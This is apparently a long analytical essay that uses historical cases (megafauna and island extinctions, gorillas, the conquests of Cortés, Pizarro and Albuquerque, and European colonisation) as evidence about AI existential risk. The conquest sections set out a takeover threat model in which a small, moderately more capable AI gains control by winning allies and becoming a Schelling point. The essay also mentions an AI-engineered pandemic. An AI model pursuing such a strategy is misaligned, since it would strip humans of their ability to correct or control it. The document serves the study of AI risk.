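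Spores of fungi that grow in the dung of large plant-eaters provide further evidence. Where these spores become rare in old sediments, large animals had probably become rare too. In north-eastern Australia this happened about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much, and in parts of North America it happened before the last sharp cold spell. But at sites in south-eastern Brazil and the Peruvian Andes, the decline overlapped with a change in climate. Svenning and colleagues reply that animals there had survived many similar changes.

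Growth layers in mastodon tusks, which are like tree rings, show that mastodons were maturing at younger ages in the last thousand years before they went extinct. Hungry animals usually mature later, so this fits hunting better than a food shortage.

Svenning also worked on Sandom's paper, so the two are less independent than they may look. Still, the human explanation has a large advantage because it covers losses at widely different dates in Australia, the Americas and the Pacific islands, while a climatic explanation would need a different event for each.

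### The case for climate

The strongest evidence for climate as a cause of the extinctions comes from North America. Stewart and colleagues asked whether the number of large animals there fell as the human population grew or as the temperature changed. They estimated both populations from radiocarbon dates. If more mammoth bones date from one century than from another, more mammoths were probably alive in that century. Similarly, more hearths probably mean more people.

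A radiocarbon date is a range of possible years, which makes counting harder. Earlier researchers added the ranges together into a single curve, but this mixes real population changes with uncertainty about the dates. Stewart and colleagues instead generated many possible sequences of events, each consistent with the dates, and looked for relationships across all of them. They used 521 dated animal remains, 938 dates from archaeological records and a temperature record from Greenland ice.

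The study found no relationship between the number of people and the number of large animals from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, but animal numbers fell when temperatures fell. The result was the same for mammoths, mastodons and other groups taken separately. The researchers think the most likely cause of the declines was the Younger Dryas, an abrupt cold period that began about 12,900 years ago and brought rapid changes in vegetation.

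Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had compiled the same data and analysed them with the older method. They linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. The choice of method therefore considerably affects whether extinctions are attributed to hunting or to climate.

Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, argued that the data were inadequate to settle the question with either method. They judged that about a quarter of the dates attributed to humans in the main period did not come from archaeological contexts. Bones also decay over time, so fewer survive from earlier, colder periods. Animal numbers and temperature could therefore appear to rise together even if neither affected the other.

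In Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022), *Reply to*, the original team removed the disputed dates and looked only at the period from 14,200 to 11,700 years ago, when the climate both warmed and cooled. They got the same result, but agreed that the data have serious limitations and that larger datasets could change the conclusion again.

Their finding is evidence against the idea that a fast-growing human population killed off the American megafauna by mass hunting, but it is much weaker evidence that the extinction would have happened without people. A small, stable population of hunters could have done great damage to slow-breeding animals without producing a correlation with human numbers. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that people may have broken up animal populations or wiped out ones already in decline. A cold period 12,900 years ago also does not help explain extinctions in Australia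 nearly 30,000 years earlier.

Humans were therefore very probably the main cause worldwide, but how much climate contributed in North America and northern Eurasia is still unresolved. Svenning and colleagues find little support for any major influence of climate, but the North American evidence doesn't justify that much confidence.

### Islands

About 90 percent of recorded bird extinctions happened on islands, but bird bones are fragile and many species have left no known trace. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many extinctions are missing from the record. The researchers modelled the known fossil extinctions on 69 groups of islands, allowing for how thoroughly each had been searched. They then calculated how many extinctions they would expect to find if every group had been searched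 as thoroughly as New Zealand, whose fossil birds are unusually well studied.

One estimate is that about 1,430 bird species, or one in nine, have gone extinct in the last 126,000 years, and that human activities likely contributed to almost all of these losses. Fossils and written records account for around 640 of the species. The rest, more than half, are inferred from a model.

The losses came in waves. One peaked around 840 BCE, as people settled islands in the western Pacific. The largest peaked around 1300 CE, after people reached Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. All nine species of moa, large flightless birds, died out in New Zealand. The extinction rate at that peak was about 80 times the natural rate that Cooke and colleagues assume. Small human populations, which brought rats, pigs and dogs with them, were enough to cause these losses.

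Hominins who reached islands during the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, seem to have been less destructive than much later arrivals. *No evidence for widespread island extinctions after Pleistocene hominin arrival* (Louys, Braje and colleagues, 2021) compared archaeological and fossil records from these islands. It found that the Pleistocene arrivals "often had minimal impacts on biodiversity loss", according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Past Humans Not the Cause of Island Extinctions* (2021).

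There are exceptions. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* reports that Mediterranean islands lost 88.9 percent of their unique mammals around the end of the Pleistocene, at about the time hunter-gatherers settled them. It also mentions a dwarf relative of the elephant that vanished from Flores about 900,000 years ago, soon after hominins first reached the area, but treats the link as only a possibility. Most islands also have a sparse fossil record, so some early losses may have gone undetected.

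The contrast is useful despite those exceptions. Some of the early islanders were *Homo sapiens*, and nobody has shown that they were less intelligent than the people who settled New Zealand. *Scientists’ warning*, a review of threats to island species, attributes the later damage to changes in farming, technology, political organisation, navigation and population. These all count as capability in the broad sense. If the contrast is real, a species that lived safely beside humans for thousands of years could still die out after humans became more capable or introduced rats.

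### How humans cause extinctions

Hunting is the best explanation for the loss of the largest animals, and it doesn't take much hunting to wipe them out. Suppose a population of large animals can grow by at most 4 percent a year without hunting. If hunters kill 5 percent a year, the population shrinks by about 1 percent a year, and 10,000 animals become 100 in about 460 years. Hunters might not have noticed this decline, because they saw only a small part of it in their lifetimes. The same rate of hunting makes little difference to an animal that can double its numbers in a year.

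This arithmetic also helps explain two facts that critics have used against the hunting explanation. Archaeologists have found relatively few places where people killed large animals, and people lived alongside some of those animals for thousands of years. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues accept that the extinctions were usually too slow for the "blitzkrieg" version of the theory, in which hunters swept across a continent and killed nearly everything as they went.

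The calculation assumes that hunters kill the same share of the animals even as the animals become rare. This is plausible if the hunters live mainly on other food and kill a mammoth whenever they meet one. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a predator has reason to spare prey it depends on, but people could switch to deer, fish and plants. A hunter who spared a mammoth also couldn't be sure that the next group would spare it.

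In some places, species face greater dangers than hunting. *Open border ecosystems* cites an estimate that introduced predators, such as cats and rats, contributed to 58 percent of recent extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles. Many island birds nested on the ground and had never met a predatory mammal. Introduced diseases do similar harm, and mosquitoes that people brought to Hawaii still spread malaria among its forest birds. Clearing land for farming removes food and shelter even if nobody harms an animal directly.

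In all of these cases except hunting, people need not have had any interest in the species they destroyed. The settlers of the Pacific did not set out to exterminate flightless rails, and many of them probably never knew that rats were wiping the birds out. Even the mammoth hunters presumably wanted meat and would have preferred more mammoths.

### Which species die out

Body size is the best predictor of which species died out in the ice-age extinctions. About 81 percent of plant-eating mammals above a tonne disappeared, but very few mammals between 1 and 9 kilograms did. *After the mammoths* notes that such a pattern is unusual, because for most of the great extinctions in Earth's history it is hard to say which traits put a species at risk. Size matters largely because big animals breed slowly and live at low densities. They also provide a lot of meat, and many of the largest had no natural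 predators as adults, so they may have had little defence against people with spears and fire.

A small range also makes extinction more likely, particularly on islands, where a species has nowhere else to go. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* finds that 3.12 percent of land vertebrates confined to islands have gone extinct since 1500, compared with 0.30 percent of other land vertebrates. In ice-age North America, however, species with small ranges did not die out at an unusually high rate, so range size seems to have mattered less there.

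The third factor is the animals' previous experience of hominins. Large African animals evolved alongside human ancestors and may have adapted to them gradually, while American animals had no such preparation before they met skilled hunters. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, suggests that humans might likewise reduce the danger from AI by evolving together with it.

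But adaptation is only one possible explanation for Africa's apparent safety. Its most vulnerable species may have died out before the period that researchers usually count, perhaps because of earlier hominins. Africa would then look safe because of a selection effect, since the count would omit those earlier losses. Diseases that held down human numbers may also have helped animals survive. And if African animals did adapt, they had hundreds of thousands of years or more to do it.

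A species' intelligence did not reliably protect it from extinction. Elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet most of their close relatives disappeared and only three species remain. Mainland southern Asia lost several kinds of orangutan, and China lost a species of gibbon within the last few thousand years. Mice are thriving, although they are less intelligent than any of these animals.

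Intelligence may still have helped somewhat. Among mammals of similar size, the survivors tended to have larger brains than the species that died out, which could mean that more flexible behaviour improved an animal's chances. But brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence. Large-brained mammals also often breed slowly, which works against them, and mastodons died out despite any advantage their intelligence gave them.

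This weakens the hope that human intelligence would protect people from a more capable AI simply because people are much more intelligent than mammoths. It doesn't rule it out, because mammoths couldn't work out what was causing their decline or organise a response, and no animal case tests whether those abilities would help.

### Extinction now

The most recent counts suggest that extinctions are slowing, although many people assume they are accelerating. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes work by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens on 912 species that died out in the last 500 years. They found that extinctions of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (the group that includes insects) peaked about a century ago and have since declined. Wiens gives part of the credit to people working to save species.

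In other ways, too, recent extinctions are narrower than the phrase "mass extinction" suggests. Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* reports that less than 2 percent of mammal genera have disappeared in 500 years. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* examines the extinction of 102 genera, 76 percent of which lived on islands, although islands have only about 20 percent of species.

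Many living species are still in danger. Saban and Wiens found that past extinctions are a poor guide to present danger, because the typical extinct species lived on an island and met an invasive predator, while the typical threatened species today lives on a mainland and is losing its habitat. According to Svenning and colleagues, about 47 percent of living mammal species above 10 kilograms are threatened, which means the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rates them vulnerable or worse. Another 12 percent are close to that level. Among land vertebrates, 34 percent of species confined to islands are threatened, compared with 19 percent of the rest.

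Cooke and colleagues also see a slight fall in the rate of bird extinction since 1939, but they are less reassured by it because officials can take decades to declare a species extinct, and some species survive in numbers too small to last. They cite forecasts of 226 to 738 further bird extinctions over the next few hundred years. These forecasts are compatible with the recent slowdown because they concern species that still survive but may be dying out.

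Extinction is also a late and fairly rare result of human pressure on other species. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the past numbers of 139 surviving species of large mammal from their genomes. More than 90 percent of the species had declined severely, and the spread of modern humans explained the declines better than climate did. These species survived, but with fewer animals and usually much less land.

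A species' decline can reverse when people become more tolerant of it. After killing wolves for centuries, Europeans largely stopped, and the number of wolves in Europe has grown by more than 1,800 percent since the early 1960s. Svenning and colleagues attribute this growth to greater tolerance, and the wolves did not become more capable during that time.

### Gorillas

There are two species of gorilla, each with two subspecies, and the four are in very different situations.

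Western lowland gorillas are by far the most numerous. Surveys estimated that about 360,000 lived in the forests of western central Africa in 2013, but the population was falling by nearly 3 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 25 years. Cross River gorillas, on the border of Nigeria and Cameroon, number only about 300. Grauer's gorillas, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to fewer than 7,000 in estimates from the early 2020s. The IUCN classes all three as critically endangered, its highest risk category for species still living in the wild.

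Mountain gorilla numbers, by contrast, have grown. In the early 1980s only about 250 were left in the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. By 2018 there were more than 600 there, and just over 1,000 in total including a second population, mostly in Uganda. That year the IUCN changed their status from critically endangered to endangered.

Gorillas have most of the traits that made the ice-age animals vulnerable. They are large, and a female usually has one infant every four to six years, so even light hunting can outpace births. People kill gorillas for meat, and logging roads make it easier for hunters to reach them. Snares set for antelope also catch gorillas. In the eastern Congo, war and mining have made it hard for rangers to work. Human decisions don't explain all of the decline, because Ebola has also killed thousands of western gorillas.

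The recovery of the mountain gorillas took unusual effort. Rangers patrol for poachers and remove snares, and vets go into the forest to treat sick or injured gorillas. Tourists pay a great deal to see the gorillas, which gives governments and some local people a reason to keep them alive. Tourists can also infect the gorillas, so they have to keep their distance. Few other wild animals receive this much attention, and it would be hard to care for hundreds of thousands of lowland gorillas in the same way.

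Humans dominate both mountain gorillas and their closest relatives, Grauer's gorillas, but mountain gorillas are recovering while Grauer's gorillas have declined steeply. The difference between the two subspecies comes mainly from what people nearby have done. The mountain gorillas' intelligence and strength don't explain it.

Humans also don't decide the fate of gorillas according to a single plan. Rangers, tourists, miners and hunters all affect what happens to them, often in conflicting ways, and hardly any of these people want gorillas to go extinct. Even the protected mountain gorillas depend on money, peace and continued human interest, none of which they can secure themselves.

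## How did small European expeditions bring down large states?

Unlike the mammoths and moas that people hunted, the peoples of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean could bargain with the newcomers or join one group of them against another, and many did both. Their choices explain much of how a few hundred Europeans at a time took control of places with thousands of times as many people.

### Why Kokotajlo chose the conquistadors

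*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses Cortés's conquest of Mexico, Pizarro's conquest of Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each man's force was tiny compared with the states he attacked, and each succeeded within a few years. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not vastly better. They often had to learn about the places they invaded as they went, and they also fought other Europeans. Kokotajlo concludes that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly. An AI might therefore take over without godlike technology, even if it had little power at the start.

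Kokotajlo was arguing against a view he had met among people who think about AI risk, that an AI would begin in one laboratory with few resources and so could take over the world only by becoming stronger than everyone else combined. In one version, which he calls "The China Argument", China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be enormously more capable than any person before it could. Kokotajlo thinks it matters a lot whether this is right. Carlsmith, for example, gave only a 40 percent chance that misaligned AI systems would take over even if they had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

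In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a largely diplomatic process. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey him, but he doesn't have to defeat all his rivals at once. Each victory attracts allies for the next fight, sometimes including the beaten rival. It also helps to be a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. A city that expects its neighbours to side with the Spaniards has a reason to do so first. If conquest works like this, a force's initial size is a poor predictor of its final size.

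### The three conquests in numbers

These figures are rough. Many originated with the Europeans, who had reasons to exaggerate the odds against them, and estimates of the native armies' size vary widely.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | About 500 at the start, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at the start, up to 300 at the capture of Cuzco | Usually about 1,000 |
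| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 at the final siege | Tens of thousands by late 1533 | Varied from port to port |
| Opponents | 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final siege | Perhaps 80,000 soldiers near Cajamarca | Port garrisons, and the forces of larger states |
| Duration | 1519–1521 | Capital taken in 1533, last resistance ended in 1572 | Most of the ports by 1513 |
| Epidemic | Began during the war | Probably came before the Spaniards | None that helped him |

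### Mexico

Cortés landed in 1519 with 13 horses and a few cannon, in defiance of the governor of Cuba. On his way inland he fought Tlaxcala, an independent state of perhaps 300,000 people. The Aztecs held the land around it and had tried for decades to absorb it. After some hard battles, the Tlaxcalans chose to ally with the Spaniards instead. That November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, as a guest. He took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for some months.

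In the spring of 1520 the governor sent Pánfilo de Narváez with about 900 men to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with fewer than 300 Spaniards, surprised Narváez and took most of the defeated men into his own army. Meanwhile the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was besieged with them. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out, but despite their horses, steel and guns they lost several hundred men, and by some estimates more than a thousand.

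Thousands of Tlaxcalans had already been fighting beside Cortés in the city before this defeat, and many died there, although Kokotajlo dates the alliance to after it. The Spaniards then took refuge in Tlaxcala, whose leaders could easily have destroyed them but chose to continue the war against the Aztecs. When the final siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the attacking army. Cortés had also brought a shipbuilder, who organised the construction of 13 small warships that took control of the lake around the city. Even so, the Aztecs repelled a major assault at the end of June, killed dozens of captured Spaniards, and held out until August.

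Historians now treat the Spaniards' native allies as central to the conquest. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Publishers Weekly's review of the book summarises his view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* describes a group of newer books that go further by declining to sort the participants into clear winners and losers.

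If Restall is right, two armies of roughly similar size fought over a city in Mexico, and one of them included a thousand Spaniards. The usual question, how five hundred men defeated an empire of millions, therefore slightly misdescribes the war. The harder question is why the Spaniards, the smallest partner in the winning coalition, ended up in charge of it.

Kokotajlo also asks why no ambitious local ruler exploited the quarrels among the Spaniards as they had exploited local ones. He thinks Spanish diplomatic skill is part of the answer but suspects that other factors explain most of it. One plausible reason is that the Spaniards could bring in more people, horses and weapons from overseas, which no city in Mexico could do. Another is that the allies wanted different things. The Tlaxcalans wanted to destroy Aztec power, and they succeeded. The Spaniards later broke treaties with their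 allies and took control of the whole region, but Tlaxcala kept a favoured status and was treated better than most. From the Tlaxcalans' position in 1519, joining Cortés was not obviously a mistake.

### Peru

The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one and no more united. According to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled 8 to 10 million people. Many of their subjects remembered being independent. The Cañari, in what is now Ecuador, had held off Inca armies for years before they submitted, and they later fought for the Spaniards. From 1529 to 1532, Atahualpa and Huáscar, two sons of the late emperor, fought each other for the throne, and Pizarro marched inland just as Atahualpa won.

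Time's *Guns Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) puts the odds against Pizarro at 476 to one, which implies an Inca army of about 80,000 against his 168 Spaniards. Nearly all those soldiers stayed outside the town of Cajamarca, where Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa on 16 November 1532, and took no part in the encounter. Portal (2019), a University of Texas magazine, objects to calling it a battle. The two sides had been exchanging messages, and Pizarro had sent gifts and offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies. Atahualpa came to the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed some 2,000 or more and took Atahualpa prisoner.

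For the next eight months Atahualpa gave orders from captivity, and his officials obeyed them and collected an enormous ransom. The Spaniards then executed him and, with native allies, took the capital, Cuzco, in November 1533. The empire was unusually vulnerable to his capture because it obeyed one man. Seizing him let the Spaniards control a working government, which was much easier than defeating it.

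The Spaniards took far longer to gain control. They ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped in 1536 and besieged them in Cuzco for ten months. His forces wiped out four columns of reinforcements and, early in 1537, repelled an attack by about 100 Spaniards and many more native allies, but he never retook the capital. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas*, the guerrilla war lasted 36 years, and the last independent Inca state fell in 1572. Restall devotes a chapter to what he calls "the myth of completion".

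Kokotajlo has a good reply to this in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, an online discussion he started later in 2020. He thinks the important date is when the conquered could no longer realistically throw the invaders out, even if full control came decades later. The equivalent date matters for people worried about AI because after it they could no longer correct a mistake. But such a date is hard to identify, even in hindsight. Manco's siege suggests that the Incas still had some chance more than three years after Cajamarca.

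### The Indian Ocean

Albuquerque's opponents had technology much closer to his own. In several battles they had more cannon and gunpowder than he did, though Kokotajlo judges Portuguese ships, armour and guns to have been somewhat better. In 1506 Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan the capture of ports that would let Portugal shut its rivals out of the region's trade. He took Goa in 1510 at the urging of a local privateer, who supplied men and information, and he took Malacca in 1511. Like the conquistadors in America, he found allies by exploiting local conflicts.

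Albuquerque didn't take over any of the large empires around the Indian Ocean, and he didn't try to. Ports suited the Portuguese because they had good ships. They could choose when to arrive, bombard a port from the water, leave if things went badly, and supply the port by sea once they held it. One participant in the *Predictions* discussion called the Portuguese a very minor power in India, with only tenuous holdings in East Africa. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. That's fair, but Malacca was one city, and taking it was a much smaller achievement than taking Peru.

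The plan also went less smoothly than Kokotajlo suggests when he writes that Albuquerque had completed it by 1513. That year Albuquerque attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to capture it. He did not gain firm control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

### Horses, steel and experience

In America the Europeans had a large military advantage, but little of it came from guns. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* notes that Pizarro had only a dozen handguns, which were slow to load and mainly useful for frightening people. Steel swords and lances cut through quilted armour, whereas Inca clubs rarely killed a man in a steel helmet (see also John Guilmartin's chapter on the invasion, "The cutting edge", in Andrien and Adorno (1991), *Transatlantic encounters*). Horses probably mattered even more. Adam Herring, a specialist in pre-Columbian art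 quoted by his university, SMU, says that the Incas were overconfident because they didn't understand what horses and metal weapons could do.

Kokotajlo reached a similar ranking after reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of both conquests. He put horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and he thought ships might belong near the top in Mexico. The Aztecs adapted to much of this, but they never quite learned to use long pikes to stop cavalry. Armour didn't make the Spaniards invulnerable, and in Mexico they came close to destruction several times. Many of them swapped their metal armour there for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

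Kokotajlo doubts that equipment was enough. He doesn't believe that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He infers that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. They had been invading unfamiliar societies since their conquest of the Canary Islands, and Pizarro talked to Cortés before setting out with much the same plan. The Incas, as far as Kokotajlo could find, had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro past their forts, came unarmed to meet him, and kept obeying their captive emperor while the Spaniards stalled.

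The thought experiment has another possible explanation. Five hundred local warriors would have belonged to a city that already had enemies, so other cities might have been slower to join them than to join strangers. But experience clearly mattered, and a later Spanish failure supports this. The New York Review of Books tells the story of Paquiquineo, a convert from the coast of what is now Virginia. He spent four years in Cuba, then returned home in 1570 as the translator for a Jesuit mission. Once the ships had left, he led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans, and King Philip II then cancelled further exploration of that coast. A mission is a much easier target than an army, but this time the local leader knew the Spaniards well from his years among them.

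Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) rejects an older explanation, that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, as do Restall and Kokotajlo. The book traces the story to writers such as Francisco López de Gómara, who had been chaplain to the elderly Cortés and published it in 1552 without ever having been to the Americas. If the story were true, we could learn very little from the conquest about how people respond to a more capable rival.

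These advantages made the conquistadors the more capable party, man for man. But their capability helped them largely by making them useful to other people. A few dozen armoured horsemen could decide a battle between two native armies, which made them valuable allies, though they couldn't hold down a country alone.

### Did disease do the work?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo's original post says little about smallpox and so leaves out the main cause. Europeans had long lived with smallpox, measles and similar diseases and had some immunity, while people in the Americas had none. On Barnett's reading of the historians, epidemics destroyed the American states and the conquistadors took advantage of the collapse. He also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had such immunity, until the late nineteenth century. If he is right, Mexico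 and Peru are poor evidence about the effects of small advantages in technology and strategy. He thought they would be better evidence about what a pandemic could do, including one an AI engineered.

Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Albuquerque. He also argued that the numbers in America were too unequal for disease to have made them even. If an epidemic destroys 90 percent of a state's strength, an invader who faced odds of 10,000 to one still faces odds of 1,000 to one. For a while he qualified his conclusion by saying it held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* includes both the caveat and his later note withdrawing it.

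The arithmetic is correct, but population is a better guide to how much the Spaniards stood to win than to how much resistance they had to overcome. Barnett replied that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because commanders and officials die, survivors are sick or caring for the sick, and crops go unharvested. Kokotajlo could fairly say that 90 percent was too high for the time of the conquests, and he thought the real figure was nearer half. But the odds of 10,000 to one are misleading too, because most of those 10,000 people never fought the Spaniards and some joined the Spanish side.

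The dates of the epidemics are more informative, and they give different answers for Mexico and Peru.

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, by most accounts with the Narváez expedition. By then Cortés had already won over the Tlaxcalans, entered Tenochtitlan and captured its emperor, so disease can't explain any of that. But he had lost the city by early July, and the epidemic struck it that autumn, before he returned. It killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven him out, after a reign of about 80 days. It also killed many Tlaxcalans, including Maxixcatzin, one of the leaders who had made the alliance, so both armies suffered. Without the help of disease, then, Cortés briefly controlled the city through a hostage and then retreated disastrously. He might have won anyway. Before reading Prescott, Kokotajlo predicted in writing that Cortés would turn out to have had more than a 10 percent chance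 of winning without the disease. Afterwards he judged that the chance was definitely more than 10 percent and possibly more than 50. This is one reader's guess from one old book, but even a 10 percent chance would support his claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, though it would also mean that Cortés should have expected to lose.

In Peru the epidemic probably came before the civil war. Around 1526 a disease that many historians identify as smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and then his chosen heir, and the war between Huáscar and Atahualpa followed. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists superior technology, local alliances, disease and the civil war as things Pizarro exploited, but the last two are hard to separate. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common, with or without epidemics, and that any civil war would have been enough. He may be right, but his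 argument still implies that Pizarro needed a civil war.

So Kokotajlo was too quick to withdraw his caveat. A serious division among the opponents was probably essential to every step, but disease was not. In Peru disease helped create the division, while in Mexico the division was much older than the smallpox. Disease mattered least in Albuquerque's case, as Kokotajlo says, but the Europeans also took the least there.

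Disease also matters to the question of extinction. Over the following century the native population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90 percent, and epidemics caused most of the deaths. The Spaniards had no reason to want these deaths, because they wanted subjects who would work and pay tribute. The peoples of Mexico and Peru lost control of their states, much of their wealth and a great many lives, but they did not go extinct.

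### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of picking convenient cases. He replies that luck or genius might explain one great conqueror, but they are unlikely to explain three from the same small region in about thirty years. He hadn't heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that someone similar must exist, and quickly found him. He also denies that these were a few successes among many failed expeditions, since the Spaniards conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca.

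Finding Albuquerque was a real but weak test of the idea, because he was looking for a success. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The leaders of two of these parties had almost all the advantages he uses to explain the successes.

In 1528 Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten eight years earlier, landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men. He found no rich state to capture, lost contact with his ships and died at sea trying to reach Mexico on a makeshift boat. Four of the men who had marched inland reached Spanish territory in 1536.

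Hernando de Soto was even better prepared. He had led horsemen at Cajamarca and seen Pizarro's method work. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, more horses than Pizarro had soldiers at Cajamarca. He used the same method, taking chiefs hostage and demanding food and porters from their people. But each chief ruled only a small territory, so holding one gave the Spaniards no power over the next. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men got out alive the following year.

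Other places resisted for similar reasons. A participant in the *Predictions* discussion argued that the Maya held out better than the Aztecs because they were already divided into many small states, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Division could therefore help the weaker side as well as hurt it. Invaders could find potential allies both in an empire with resentful subjects and in a region of small independent communities, but only the empire had a central government to capture. Strong states could also defeat Europeans in battle, as Chinese fleets did to the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

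Kokotajlo could reply that Narváez and de Soto don't count as failures to conquer an empire, because they never found one. By that count, the expeditions that found empires in the Americas conquered two out of two. But two cases make a very small sample, and they aren't independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés. If Cortés had died on the retreat from Tenochtitlan, Pizarro might have tried something else or stayed in Panama.

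None of this weakens Kokotajlo's actual claim, which is that a conqueror need not begin with more power than everyone else combined. One clear example is enough to show this, regardless of how he chose it, and Mexico is one even after accounting for the allies and smallpox. A small group with a moderate advantage entered a much larger political system, joined one side of its conflicts and ended up in control. An AI could in principle do the same if enough people had reasons to side with it.

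How often this happens is a different matter, and three famous victories and two disasters are too few to settle it.

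## How often did technologically stronger societies come to rule weaker ones?

Between the 1460s and the 1930s, western European states colonised about five in every six of the countries that now exist outside Europe. Economists have used this record to test whether the size of a technological gap predicts who comes to rule whom. The gap helps to predict it, but so do distance, disease and what the stronger side wanted.

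### Counting the colonies

*Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) is a study of why some countries became colonies early, others late and others never. An earlier version, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012), describes the data in detail. The data cover 111 countries, home to 95.4 percent of people living outside Europe. A country counts as colonised if one of eight western European powers ruled most of its territory, directly or through local rulers, at some time between 1462 and 1945. By this definition, 92 of the countries, or 83 percent, were colonised.

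Foreign powers also ruled nine of the other 19 countries. Seven, including Georgia and Uzbekistan, belonged to the Russian Empire, which the study doesn't count as a western European power. Japan ruled the other two, Korea and Taiwan. Counting rule by any technologically stronger state raises the total to 101 of 111 countries, or 91 percent.

China is a borderline case, because Britain took Hong Kong and foreign powers ran parts of its main ports. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay, who study India's economy under British rule, describe colonisation in China as "later and lighter", but note that Ertan and colleagues do not class China as colonised.

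Present-day countries are also an awkward unit for this question. The United States counts once, although settlers there fought or made treaties with hundreds of native nations. Chile counts as a colony from 1540, although the Mapuche kept most of its south for more than three centuries afterwards. A country that defeated every invader but the last still counts as colonised. Ethiopia is one of the 92 because it lost to Italy in 1936, although it had beaten Italy in 1896 and was free again in 1941.

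The 83 percent figure is therefore the share of modern countries that western Europeans ever ruled, not the share of attempts that succeeded, which nobody in this literature has counted. The share ruled at any one time was lower. Just before the Second World War, about a third of the world's people lived in colonies, dependencies or dominions.

### What predicted colonisation

Ertan and colleagues used three measures of how developed each country was before Europeans arrived: the number of years since its people took up farming, an index of how long and how widely states had governed its territory by 1500, and an index of technologies in use in 1500, such as writing, ploughs, steel and firearms. On all three measures, the average was lowest for the countries colonised first and highest for those never colonised.

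| Average for each group | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised in 1842 or later | Never colonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| State history to 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Years since farming began | 3,100 | 4,100 | 7,000 |

The countries least like Europe technologically in 1500 were the most likely to become colonies, and tended to do so soonest. In one of the working paper's estimates, moving a country from the lowest of these technology averages to the highest cuts its odds of colonisation by about 60 percent, all else equal. Odds of five to one would fall to about two to one. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that even a country with a lot of European technology was more likely than not to become a colony.

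Geography mattered at least as much as early development. By a rough measure of fit, early development alone accounts for about 25 percent of the variation in whether a country became a colony. Distance, latitude and disease account for 51 percent without early development, and all the factors together account for 56 percent. The shares overlap because several of the most developed countries, such as Japan and Korea, were also very far from Europe by sea. For the date of colonisation, the corresponding figures are 22, 34 and 47 percent.

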